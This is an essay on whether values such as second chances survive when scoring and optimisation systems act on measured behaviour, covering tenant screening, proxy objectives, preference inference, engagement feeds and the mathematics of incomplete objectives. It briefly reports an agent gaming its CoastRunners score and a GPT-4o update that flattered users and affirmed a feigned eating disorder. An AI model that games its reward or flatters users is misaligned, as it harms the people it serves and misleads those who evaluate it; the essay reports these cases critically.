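# Whether human values can be preserved when optimisation systems enforce measured behavioural patterns

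## Systems that decide from measured behaviour, and the values at stake

Lenders, landlords, employers, courts and online platforms use statistical systems to help make many of their decisions about people. Such a system uses records of how people behaved in the past to predict something measurable about someone new, such as whether she will leave rent unpaid, and the institution bases its decision on the prediction. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook on automated decisions, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) trace the rise of this practice to early successes in insurance pricing and financial risk assessment, and attribute its recent spread to machine learning. People also care about things that the records leave out, such as mercy towards someone who has changed. It is an open question whether such values can last once institutions apply these systems to everyone.

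A case from before machine learning was widespread shows what is at stake. In August 2006 Carnella Times applied to stock shelves overnight at a new Target store in Connecticut. According to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Class Action Complaint* (2018), she had stocked shelves for another large retailer, and she told Target about a misdemeanour conviction from 1996. Target offered her the job subject to a background check, then withdrew the offer when the check found two misdemeanours, both ten years old. The plaintiffs say Target's guidelines required it to reject applicants who had certain convictions from the previous seven years or who disclosed a conviction inaccurately. They do not specify which rule, if either, led Target to reject her. Bloomberg Law reported that Target agreed to pay $3.74 million to settle, and Colin Moynihan reported in a newspaper that the company acknowledged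 no wrongdoing.

Target's guidelines were fixed rules written by people. Similar refusals are now based on scores computed by a system. Fortune (2024) reported that Mary Louis was refused a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 after a "third-party service" that included a scoring algorithm turned her down. She led a class action alleging discrimination by race and income, and SafeRent Solutions, the company behind the algorithm, settled for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault. Suppose a woman with a ten-year-old conviction applies for a flat, and the landlord uses a learned score that is accurate on average.

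### How a scoring system works

Somebody first has to record behaviour, usually in a table with a row for each person and a column for each measurement. A tenant-screening report can include credit history, eviction filings, bankruptcies and criminal records, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's study of renters' complaints, *Consumer Snapshot* (2022). The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal statute on such reports, generally excludes negative items more than seven years old and bankruptcies more than ten years old. But screening companies may report convictions of any age, as the National Consumer Law Center's *FCRA Remedies When Criminal Records Lead to Rental Denials* explains.

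The designer next chooses a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The landlord wants a good tenant, but the records don't measure that directly, so the designer might choose "left rent unpaid within a year". That outcome is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something valued that is hard to measure. The true value is what the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone can write it down. Designers routinely use proxies. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that in decisions about releasing defendants before trial, the outcome of interest may be criminal activity, which nobody can observe in full, and that in health care, medical costs sometimes stand in for health. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment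 Problem*, adds that arrest records, the usual data for predictive policing, measure police activity better than they measure crime.

To fit the model, a computer then searches many possible formulas f for the one with the smallest average error over past tenants, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the record of tenant i and yᵢ is what that tenant did. This is an example of optimisation, which means searching possible actions or rules for those that score highest on a stated objective. Suppose 12 in every 100 past tenants with an old conviction left rent unpaid, compared with 6 in 100 of the others, and nothing else in the table separates the two groups. The fitted formula will give the applicant a 0.12 probability of leaving rent unpaid, which is exactly right for people with her record.

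To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to set a threshold. If the landlord gains G from a tenant who pays and loses L on one who does not, accepting an applicant with default probability p makes money on average only when (1 − p)G exceeds pL, or when p is below G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the cut-off is 0.10. The landlord therefore refuses the woman with the conviction and everyone like her, although 88 in every 100 of them would have paid. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula does not include what an applicant loses by being refused.

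The landlord then applies the threshold to every applicant. Enforcement here means using a system's output to decide what people get or may do. Barocas and colleagues call this step a leap of faith, because institutions act "as if all individuals were going to follow the rule of the aggregate". *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) raises the same concern for the person refused. It argues that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a given person when the risk of harm is high, because adding one data point to the training set can completely change the rule and whom it fits badly. On this argument, the applicant need not prove that the rule was wrong in her case. The landlord has to consider how far the rule accounts for her individual circumstances, how uncertain its output is, and how much harm a refusal would do.

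Finally, the system collects new data. The landlord learns how accepted tenants behaved but never whether the refused ones would have paid, so the next model learns from a sample that the last model selected. A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data from which it later learns. LaCroix describes one in predictive policing, where past over-policing produces more arrests in a district, which lead the next model to send still more police there.

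Real tenant screening may be much less accurate than in this example. The CFPB considers it unproven that screening reports can predict renters' behaviour. Of the roughly 26,700 complaints it received between January 2019 and September 2022, more than 17,200 concerned incorrect information, though the bureau cautions that complaints are not a statistical sample. Better records would fix many of those faults but would not help an applicant whose record is correct.

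A good proxy may also not stay good. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is made a target, which is now known as Goodhart's law. The effect matters most for values that the proxy never included, and it can be described mathematically.

### Second chances and sacred values

Measuring more or measuring better, the usual remedy for a poor proxy, does not work well for second chances or sacred values, though for different reasons.

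To give someone a second chance is to stop holding an accurately recorded past act against them. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, distinguish this from exoneration, which corrects a false record. They point out that a model can correctly estimate the higher average risk of people with a certain history and still give too little weight to evidence that one of them has changed. Adding data, such as fifteen years of lawful conduct, might help with that. But their main question is how long the past should govern a person's treatment at all, and making a model accurate, transparent and non-discriminatory does not answer it.

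Giving all hundred applicants a second chance means treating a true 0.12 risk of non-payment as if it were 0.06. The landlord would gain 88G from those who pay and lose 108G on the twelve who do not, a net cost of 20G that somebody has to bear. A second chance can thus require a decision-maker to ignore information that is both true and predictive, and a system built to minimise prediction error is not designed to do so. Legislatures have sometimes required it anyway. The ten-year limit on reporting bankruptcies applies whether or not an older bankruptcy is still predictive. Fenwick and colleagues think that a recent pattern of serious offending may legitimately count, and that an old conviction can stay in the archive while its weight in later decisions declines.

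Sacred values raise a different difficulty, which lies in the objective itself. A sacred value is one that a community believes must not be compared with or traded for ordinary goods, and a taboo trade-off is an exchange that breaks this rule, such as a life for money. Suppose a planner chooses the action a that maximises U(a) + w·S(a), where U adds up ordinary benefits, S measures how far the sacred thing remains intact, and w is a weight. Any number the planner picks for w sets an exchange rate between U and S, so a large enough gain in U will outweigh a loss in S.

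The alternative is a constraint, a condition that every permitted action must meet, no matter how much breaking it would gain. The planner then maximises U only over actions that leave S intact. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, connects such constraints to the philosophy of rights, where Robert Nozick described rights as side-constraints on action and Ronald Dworkin as trumps over general utility. Gabriel suspects that designers will find it hard to guarantee respect for rights in a system that learns mainly by maximising something, but he leaves the question open.

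A landlord can go some way towards giving applicants a second chance by deleting old convictions from the data. Deleting data does not protect a sacred value, however, and may harm it, because a route-planning system with no record of a burial ground cannot keep a road off it.

### Whether measurement strips values or exposes them

*When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* (Lindebaum, Glaser and colleagues, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022) argues that the damage begins as soon as an institution turns a human matter into numbers. It draws on the French philosopher Jacques Ellul's idea of "technique", the rational pursuit of standardised means for reaching a desired result. People must make something measurable and uniform before they can apply technique to it, and whatever they can't measure is left out. Friendship on a social media site, for example, becomes a count of likes and follows,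 which doesn't distinguish a confidant from a gym acquaintance. Efficiency starts as one aim among several and ends up taking priority over the others. *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, in the same journal, supports this view on the grounds that human judgment draws on imagination and empathy as well as reasoning, and so has an inherent moral dimension.

Their main case is the Australian welfare programme known as robodebt. Officials had previously used average income to find discrepancies in benefit claims, and staff investigated the 20,000 most extreme cases. From 2015 the government automated the process, treated every discrepancy as a debt and left recipients to disprove it. The system spread annual income evenly across the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then drew benefits for six months would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed.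 By 2019 the programme had supposedly found more than 734,000 overpayments worth A$2 billion. In 2020 the government scrapped it and promised to refund 470,000 wrongly issued debts, worth A$721 million. A parliamentary committee received evidence of at least two related suicides.

Robodebt is strong evidence that an institution trying to save money can neglect fairness, but weaker evidence against measurement itself. Fortnightly pay is also a measurement, and using it instead of annual income would have removed the error in the example. The MIT Sloan Management Review essay recommends pilots, audits and human review, and says these would very likely have prevented the scandal, which implies that the technique can be corrected.

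The opposing position starts from the defects of human judgment. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that an algorithm forces its makers to be specific, which makes the trade-offs among competing values visible. In the tenancy example, anyone with access can read off G, L and the cut-off, and work out that housing the hundred refused applicants would cost 20G. A landlord who turns people away on a bad feeling gives no such figure. Human discretion is not always kind, either. The plaintiffs in the Target case complained that the company's human reviewers applied ad hoc standards and had no systematic way to consider proof of rehabilitation. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), Kleinberg and colleagues grant that algorithms as now applied can increase the risk of discrimination. Their claim is conditional on safeguards,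 and access is the obvious one to worry about, because the CFPB found that renters rarely receive their tenant scores and do not learn how companies calculate them.

Fenwick and colleagues are alarmed by permanent records, but they accept that a model's objective can be inspected in a way that a parole board's reasoning cannot. They build on this by noting that a designer can make a risk classification expire unless someone deliberately renews it, while nobody can make a judge stop weighing what she remembers. This seems the better way to read the dispute, because a written objective gives people something to correct, provided that they can see it and that it can express the value they want to add.

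### Representation, optimisation and enforcement

Preservation requires more than that proviso. To last in such a system, a value must meet three separate conditions, and it can meet one without meeting another.

For a system to represent a value, someone must be able to write it down or convey it through examples in a form the system can use. An expiry date for old convictions is easy to write, but what distinguishes a close friend from a frequent contact is much harder to specify, and records of behaviour may not contain it.

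A proxy can track the true value well across ordinary cases but diverge from it in the cases that optimisation selects. Gabriel warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the outcome that maximises it could be disastrous when judged by the true objective. He cites an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

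A measured pattern may not hold once it is enforced, because people and institutions change their behaviour when they are scored. Universities aim at whatever the U.S. News & World Report rankings measure, as the MIT Sloan Management Review essay notes, and a poor ranking makes it harder to attract the staff and students who might improve the next one. The applicant with the old conviction faces a similar problem. Stable housing and employment often go with successful reintegration, so, as Fenwick and colleagues argue, a landlord who refuses her because of a predicted risk may help bring about the conditions that the score predicted.

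## What behaviour and choices reveal about values, and what they leave out

A system can learn an unwritten value only from examples, and the examples that institutions have in large numbers are records of what people did. The landlord's model used such records to predict behaviour. Many other systems also treat behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which a person reports when asked.

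Social media feeds depend on inferring what people value from what they do. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a post in any of ten ways, including reposting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

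### From a recorded act to a preference

A platform that infers a person's preferences from her behaviour makes an assumption at each step. It records an act, such as watching a video to the end, and counts it as a choice, which assumes that she saw an alternative she could have chosen. It treats the act as approval, although people also linger over things that upset them. Because people choose inconsistently, it then needs a rule that connects how often she chooses something with how much she wants it. Finally, it extends the result to things she has never seen by assuming that what mattered in her past choices will matter in the same way in new ones.

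For choices between two options, the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a score V and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, options with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of one point wins 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points wins 88 per cent.

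To learn preferences, a designer uses the formula in reverse, calculating scores from choices. Suppose a housing charity wants a rule for allocating flats and asks one of its trustees to choose between pairs of applicants. She prefers applicants like Ann to applicants like Ben in 73 of 100 comparisons. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so Ann's score is about one point above Ben's. If she also prefers applicants like Ben to applicants like Cal in 73 of 100 comparisons, then Ann is about two points above Cal. The model can then predict, without anyone asking the trustee about that pair, that she would choose Ann over Cal about 88 times in 100.

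This efficiency makes the method popular. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) list studies that have used pairwise choices to design rules for allocating kidneys and distributing food to food banks, and note that developers of language models also rely heavily on such choices. But the formula treats the 27 comparisons in which the trustee preferred Ben as noise around a fixed score, whether she chose him because she was tired or because a different value mattered in those cases.

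### Preferences and errors of reasoning

People do not always do what they think is best. Someone who scrolls on her phone until two every morning may prefer scrolling to sleep, or she may want to sleep but fail to stop. To infer her preferences, a system has to work out both what she wants and how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

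In their notation, a reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows π looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. But any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

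The scroller's behaviour therefore has many possible explanations. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does at each moment. She may want the opposite and always choose the action that is worst by her own values. She may want nothing and scroll out of fixed habit. Each of these fits every night of scrolling as well as the ordinary explanation that she wants to sleep but lacks self-control.

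More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows how she would act in every situation. Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, and found that choosing the simplest explanation does not lead to the sensible one. The three odd explanations are about as short as possible because each needs little beyond the policy itself, while the sensible one must also describe human biases. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation of similar length in which the person has exactly opposite values. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language and the result assumes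 a "reasonable" language, which nobody has managed to define.

Whatever a machine does based on its guess about people's values, there is some reward function that fits their behaviour and under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst the machine could have done.

Inference from behaviour can still be useful. People often attribute one another's acts to error, and they often agree about which acts are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that distinguish wants from mistakes and that observation alone cannot supply. A designer therefore has to build some in. The Bradley–Terry formula already includes the assumption that errors are random, so that whatever a person chooses more often is what she prefers. This fits much human behaviour, but when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, the mistake is wrongly counted as a preference,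 which in the scroller's case implies that she doesn't want to sleep.

### Engagement and conflicting impulses

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

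Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The user views items one at a time. While the forward-looking self is still interested, each item gives her a benefit of v on average and costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each item her interest continues with probability q. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, she moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Once her interest has run out, she gains nothing from further items and still pays W for each. The averages for a visit are

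net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so her interest lasts five items on average. The table shows the results as the content changes.

| Content | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse (p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull (p = 0.5) | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull (p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Stronger still (p = 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
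| No pull, but longer-lasting interest (p = 0, q = 0.9) | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, yet in one the user gains nothing and in the other she gains twice as much as at the start. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it pushes p above 5/6, a visit would leave her worse off overall, so her forward-looking self goes straight from her longest sessions to not visiting at all. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when content varies only in its moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

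The platform's objective in this model is to make users happy, not its own gain. It uses session length as a proxy because it cannot observe happiness. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf, using the same behavioural data, would go wrong in the same way.

Engagement can still be a useful guide, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, from 2 at p = 0 towards 2.8 as p approaches 1. The user's net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as her sessions lengthen from five items to six, but declines after that and reaches zero at about 13.6 items. The platform needs some information besides engagement to know the session length at which her net benefit peaks.

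All these results depend on treating the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly acknowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but someone who prizes spontaneity might reject this particular one.

The model does not explain why a platform searching for engagement should find moreish content more readily than good content. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more immediate, more frequent and more alike from person to person. She argues that this is especially true when people face more information than they can take in. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore become best at predicting, and then at provoking, these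 reactions. Lerman draws on earlier research in psychology and computing and reports no new data. Her claim is most plausible for feeds, where people make hundreds of small choices in a sitting, and weaker for deliberate but regular acts, such as paying rent.

### Evidence from Twitter and ChatGPT

If engagement and considered preference differ in this way, an engagement-based feed should contain material that its users say they don't want. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter between 11 and 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 US adults who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-based feed and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated all the posts in random order.

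The chronological posts serve as a baseline because people choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may reflect those choices rather than the algorithm. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed. Posts in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than chronological posts. Its political posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17). The pattern was similar when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the posts in place of the readers.

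For each post, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. They did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had selected. Yet randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site when they had the engagement-based feed and, judged by that behaviour, users favoured it.

To find out whether users would have picked the same angry posts if they could have chosen post by post, Milli and colleagues assembled a third feed from the posts each participant said she valued most. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility to the other side than the engagement-based feed. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and they drew the third feed only from posts they had already collected. The result is good evidence that considered choices differ from clicks, but a feed can also change what its users want, so it is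 poor evidence of what a platform would look like after a year of ranking by stated preference.

Deliberate feedback can also mislead a system if people give it quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One user who feigned an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed a focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, added that the update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that the company believed its changes had together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy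 in check".

OpenAI's tests before launch were poorly suited to detecting this. The company tries a new version on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are largely the same quick reactions used in training. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025), people also try the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that such tests might miss. Futurism reported that OpenAI had ignored the concerns of expert testers.

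The only source for this episode is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, which it called an early assessment. The update also changed the model's memory and used fresher data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the episode complicates the contrast between stated and revealed preferences. A thumbs-up is a stated preference because the user means to express an opinion, but she gives it in a second or two, and may be responding to flattery before she has checked the advice. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

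### Whether to trust what people say

People's considered answers about what they value are also unreliable, partly because people describe themselves as they would like to be, so designers cannot simply trust those answers over behaviour. Suppose a landlord tells a researcher that she believes in second chances, but her files show that for ten years she has refused every applicant with a conviction. Her files are the better guide to how she will treat the next such applicant, and they give her a reason to doubt her own account of her values.

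Observing what users do can also correct other people's beliefs about them. Researchers often suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later studies, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reached these videos through their own subscriptions and through links from other sites. Viewers seeking out such videos may therefore explain some of what critics had blamed on the algorithm.

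The Twitter feed built from users' stated preferences had flaws too, as it may have shown them more posts that agreed with their existing views. A user can sincerely want such a feed, but if everyone gets one, people see fewer opposing arguments, and individual ratings don't measure that loss to the public.

Neither what people say nor what they do deserves automatic priority as evidence of their values. A survey answer is itself behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too, and someone has to assume how the answer relates to what the person wants. A designer who has both kinds of evidence can at least find out where they conflict. Milli and colleagues describe one method that uses passive engagement only as far as it matches and predicts what people say they want, and another that treats a user's later return to the platform as a sign of lasting value. The second still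 relies on behaviour, but it gives the user more time to reflect. With the landlord, the conflict would be a reason to ask why she refused people. She might not care about second chances, or she might care but fear losing rent, and each case would call for a different policy.

### Priorities that single cases cannot express

Even honest and careful answers can leave out a value when each question covers only one case. Flanigan and Si show this with a version of the trolley problem, in which a rule must decide which of two groups a runaway trolley will hit. They imagine a person with three priorities for the rule. The size priority measures how often the rule spares the larger group, and the family priority measures how often it spares a group that contains one of her relatives. The proportionality priority penalises the squared gap between each protected group's share of the harm and a target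 share.

Asking someone about a single trolley case can reveal how she weighs group size and family, because she can judge both by looking at the two groups in front of her. It can't reveal how she weighs proportionality, because she can't apply that priority until she knows whom the rule spares in all the other cases. If the rule has spared one protected group too often, she should favour the other group this time. The paper calls this kind of priority "inseparable".

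They prove the consequences in a small case, which the housing charity can illustrate. There are two equally good flats and two applicants, Ann and Ben. The trustee wants to share the flats out, so a rule that gives each applicant one flat scores 1 on equality and a rule that gives one applicant both scores 0. Someone asks her who should get the first flat. It should go to Ann if Ben is getting the second and to Ben if Ann is, and these two considerations cancel out. The same happens with the second flat, so her wish for equality never shows in her answers, however many she gives.

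Now suppose that Ann is the trustee's cousin, and that the trustee gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Equality cancels out, so her answers reflect only family, and a system that fits scores to them will give Ann both flats. By the trustee's weights, that rule is worth 0.10, while giving each applicant one flat is worth 0.95. No statistical method could recover the weight she gives equality from these answers, because people with very different views on equality would give the same ones.

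An inseparable priority can also lead to choices that mislead the system. Suppose the trustee cares only about proportionality and thinks that Ann should get 55 per cent of the benefit and Ben 45 per cent. The best rule still gives each of them one flat, with a penalty of only 0.005, compared with 0.405 for giving both to Ann and 0.605 for giving both to Ben. When someone asks about the first flat, the trustee leans towards Ann on balance, because choosing Ann rules out the worst outcome, in which Ben gets both. She leans the same way on the second flat. The system therefore infers that she wants Ann to have both, although she wants nearly equal shares.

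These examples are artificially symmetrical. The proof for the first also requires the trustee to treat every possible pattern of other decisions alike when she answers. If she knew that Ben was getting the second flat, she would say Ann. But real allocation rules have the same problem, because many of the things people want from a rule concern its overall pattern of decisions. A trustee might want a fair share of flats to go to people with old convictions. That wish does not determine whether a particular applicant with a conviction should come before a particular applicant without one, so a charity that learned only from such comparisons could miss it entirely.

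Forcing people to choose also hides whether they are torn or indifferent. Suppose a trolley will hit either a woman's mother or 1,000 strangers, and the woman gives a weight of 0.4 each to saving more people and saving family. Leaving proportionality aside, each option has 0.4 in its favour. Flanigan and Si keep these two totals separate. The sum, 0.8, shows that a great deal is at stake for her, and the difference, zero, shows that she is torn. If the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both totals are zero, so their difference is too. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference, so it gives fifty-fifty odds in both cases.

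People find such choices hard. Flanigan and Si re-examined transcripts of 20 interviews in which each participant talked through three choices between kidney patients. They found at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, in 18 of the 20. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To measure the effect of forcing an answer, researchers simulated people with 40 different sets of priorities. When a simulated person was torn or indifferent, she tossed a coin, followed her most important priority that favoured either side, or picked the candidate most like herself. The learned weights were wrong by between 14 and 24 per cent of the maximum possible error. On average, the resulting rules lost only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the value available in a decision. In the worst single decision they lost between 17 and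 39 per cent, so a rule that works well in ordinary cases can still fail someone badly in a rare one.

Letting people say they were undecided made the estimated weights much more accurate in these simulations. At a middling level of indecision, a system that accepted "conflicted" and "indifferent" as answers recovered the weights to within 0.05, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014. A system that received only forced choices had an error of 0.16, even though those choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, and one that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.34. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as two separate ones. Undecided answers help because they show that the considerations on each side are weak or nearly balanced, which narrows down the possible weights more than a bare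 choice does.

The advantage over forced choices disappeared when the simulated people were undecided about almost everything. Real people might also use the option to avoid the effort of thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The system in their simulations was also able to choose its questions to get the most information from each answer. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain with real respondents.

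An undecided option does not help reveal a priority that leaves no trace in single cases. For priorities that leave some trace, Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning. The system first asks people to describe in their own words how the rule should and should not behave. Someone turns each description into a formula that scores whole rules, as in the trolley example. The system then uses comparisons only to estimate each priority's weight, and asks people to explain their answers in case they reveal a priority missing from the list. With the proportionality formula, the system would no longer treat the trustee's slight lean towards Ann as a wish to give her everything. The wish for equality that cancelled out completely would appear on the list, but estimating its weight would still require another kind of question, such as a choice between two complete allocations.

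Nobody has yet tried the full procedure with real participants, and much depends on how words are translated into formulas. If the trustee says that the charity should give people second chances, she might mean that a certain share of its flats should go to applicants with convictions, or that a conviction should stop counting after seven years, whatever share results. Those are different formulas, and she may not know which she meant until she sees a case where they give different results.

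## What happens to an unmeasured value when a proxy is maximised

Any formula the charity's trustee chooses will probably leave something out. Suppose the charity scores its allocations on rent collected and repairs completed, but not on second chances, and has a computer find the allocation with the highest score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this situation, in which a machine maximises an incomplete version of what people want.

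### Why an omitted feature falls to its minimum

In the model, a list of numbers called features describes the state of the world, and more of each feature is better. For the charity, the features might be rent collected, repairs completed and second chances given. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some of them, because the designer cannot measure the rest or did not think of them. A cost function, which rises with every feature, limits how much of everything is feasible at once. Each feature also has a lower bound, such as zero second chances. The machine changes the world step by step within these limits until the proxy is as high as possible.

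Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose it settled with second chances still above zero. The machine could cut them slightly without lowering the proxy, which does not depend on them, and raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on collecting rent. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The argument holds however much people value second chances and however little extra rent the cut pays for.

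In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the machine maximises x alone. The table shows its path from (3, 3), assuming that it leaves beauty unchanged until it can only increase happiness by reducing beauty.

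| Happiness x | Beauty y | True utility x + y | Beauty given up per unit of happiness for the next small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.00 | none |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

At first the machine uses spare resources, and true utility rises along with the proxy. Once those run out, it has to give up more and more beauty for each further gain in happiness. It continues even when a small gain in happiness means losing nineteen times as much beauty, because the proxy doesn't include beauty, and anyone watching only x would see steady improvement.

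Choosing different features to measure does not necessarily help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a website that recommends content, whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. These four compete for users' limited attention. When the proxy combined revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. With every other pair of features as the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

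### When people end up worse off than before

An omitted feature can fall to its minimum without making things worse overall. If the machine in Neth's example starts at (2, 2), which is worth only 4, it still ends at (4.25, 0), and people gain 0.25. Showing that maximising a proxy does harm requires a further condition on what people value and what is feasible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than that level. Features that have diminishing returns or take increasing resources to raise tend to satisfy the condition. When it holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given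 level, provided the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough.

Neth objects that the argument depends too heavily on the proviso. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the machine that starts at (2, 2) improves matters, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the machine would end at about (4.32, −10), worth −5.68. So Compactness alone cannot establish that a particular proxy will do harm. He also objects that Compactness excludes too many reasonable values, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose someone rescales true utility to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than which. Maximising happiness still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

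He suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If this condition holds, the machine cannot reach the best outcome, because it ends with all the omitted features at their minimum. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state in which that feature has fallen to its minimum is worse than the present one. If this one holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

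Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either start, but satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3). The start at (3, 3) is worth 6, which is more than the 4.25 available without any beauty, while the start at (2, 2) is worth less than that. Neth measures the damage in two ways, which correspond to the two conditions. Compared with the best feasible state, maximising happiness loses 2.40, which is also the value of learning the true utility function and maximising that instead. Compared with doing nothing, maximising happiness loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

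These conditions also require less from the people whose values are at stake. For Actual Balance, they only have to rank outcomes from better to worse, and for Minimal Balance, they only have to identify the best ones. A community could therefore accept either condition without agreeing on how much mercy is worth a given amount of rent.

However, Actual Balance is a claim about the present and has to be checked case by case. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its papers currently have some significance, and if they lost all of it, no number of papers would make up for the loss. The condition is less plausible for a value that people already neglect. A landlord who for ten years has refused every applicant with a conviction gives no second chances now, so a scoring system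 cannot reduce them. Her applicants still have reason to complain that the system keeps things as they are.

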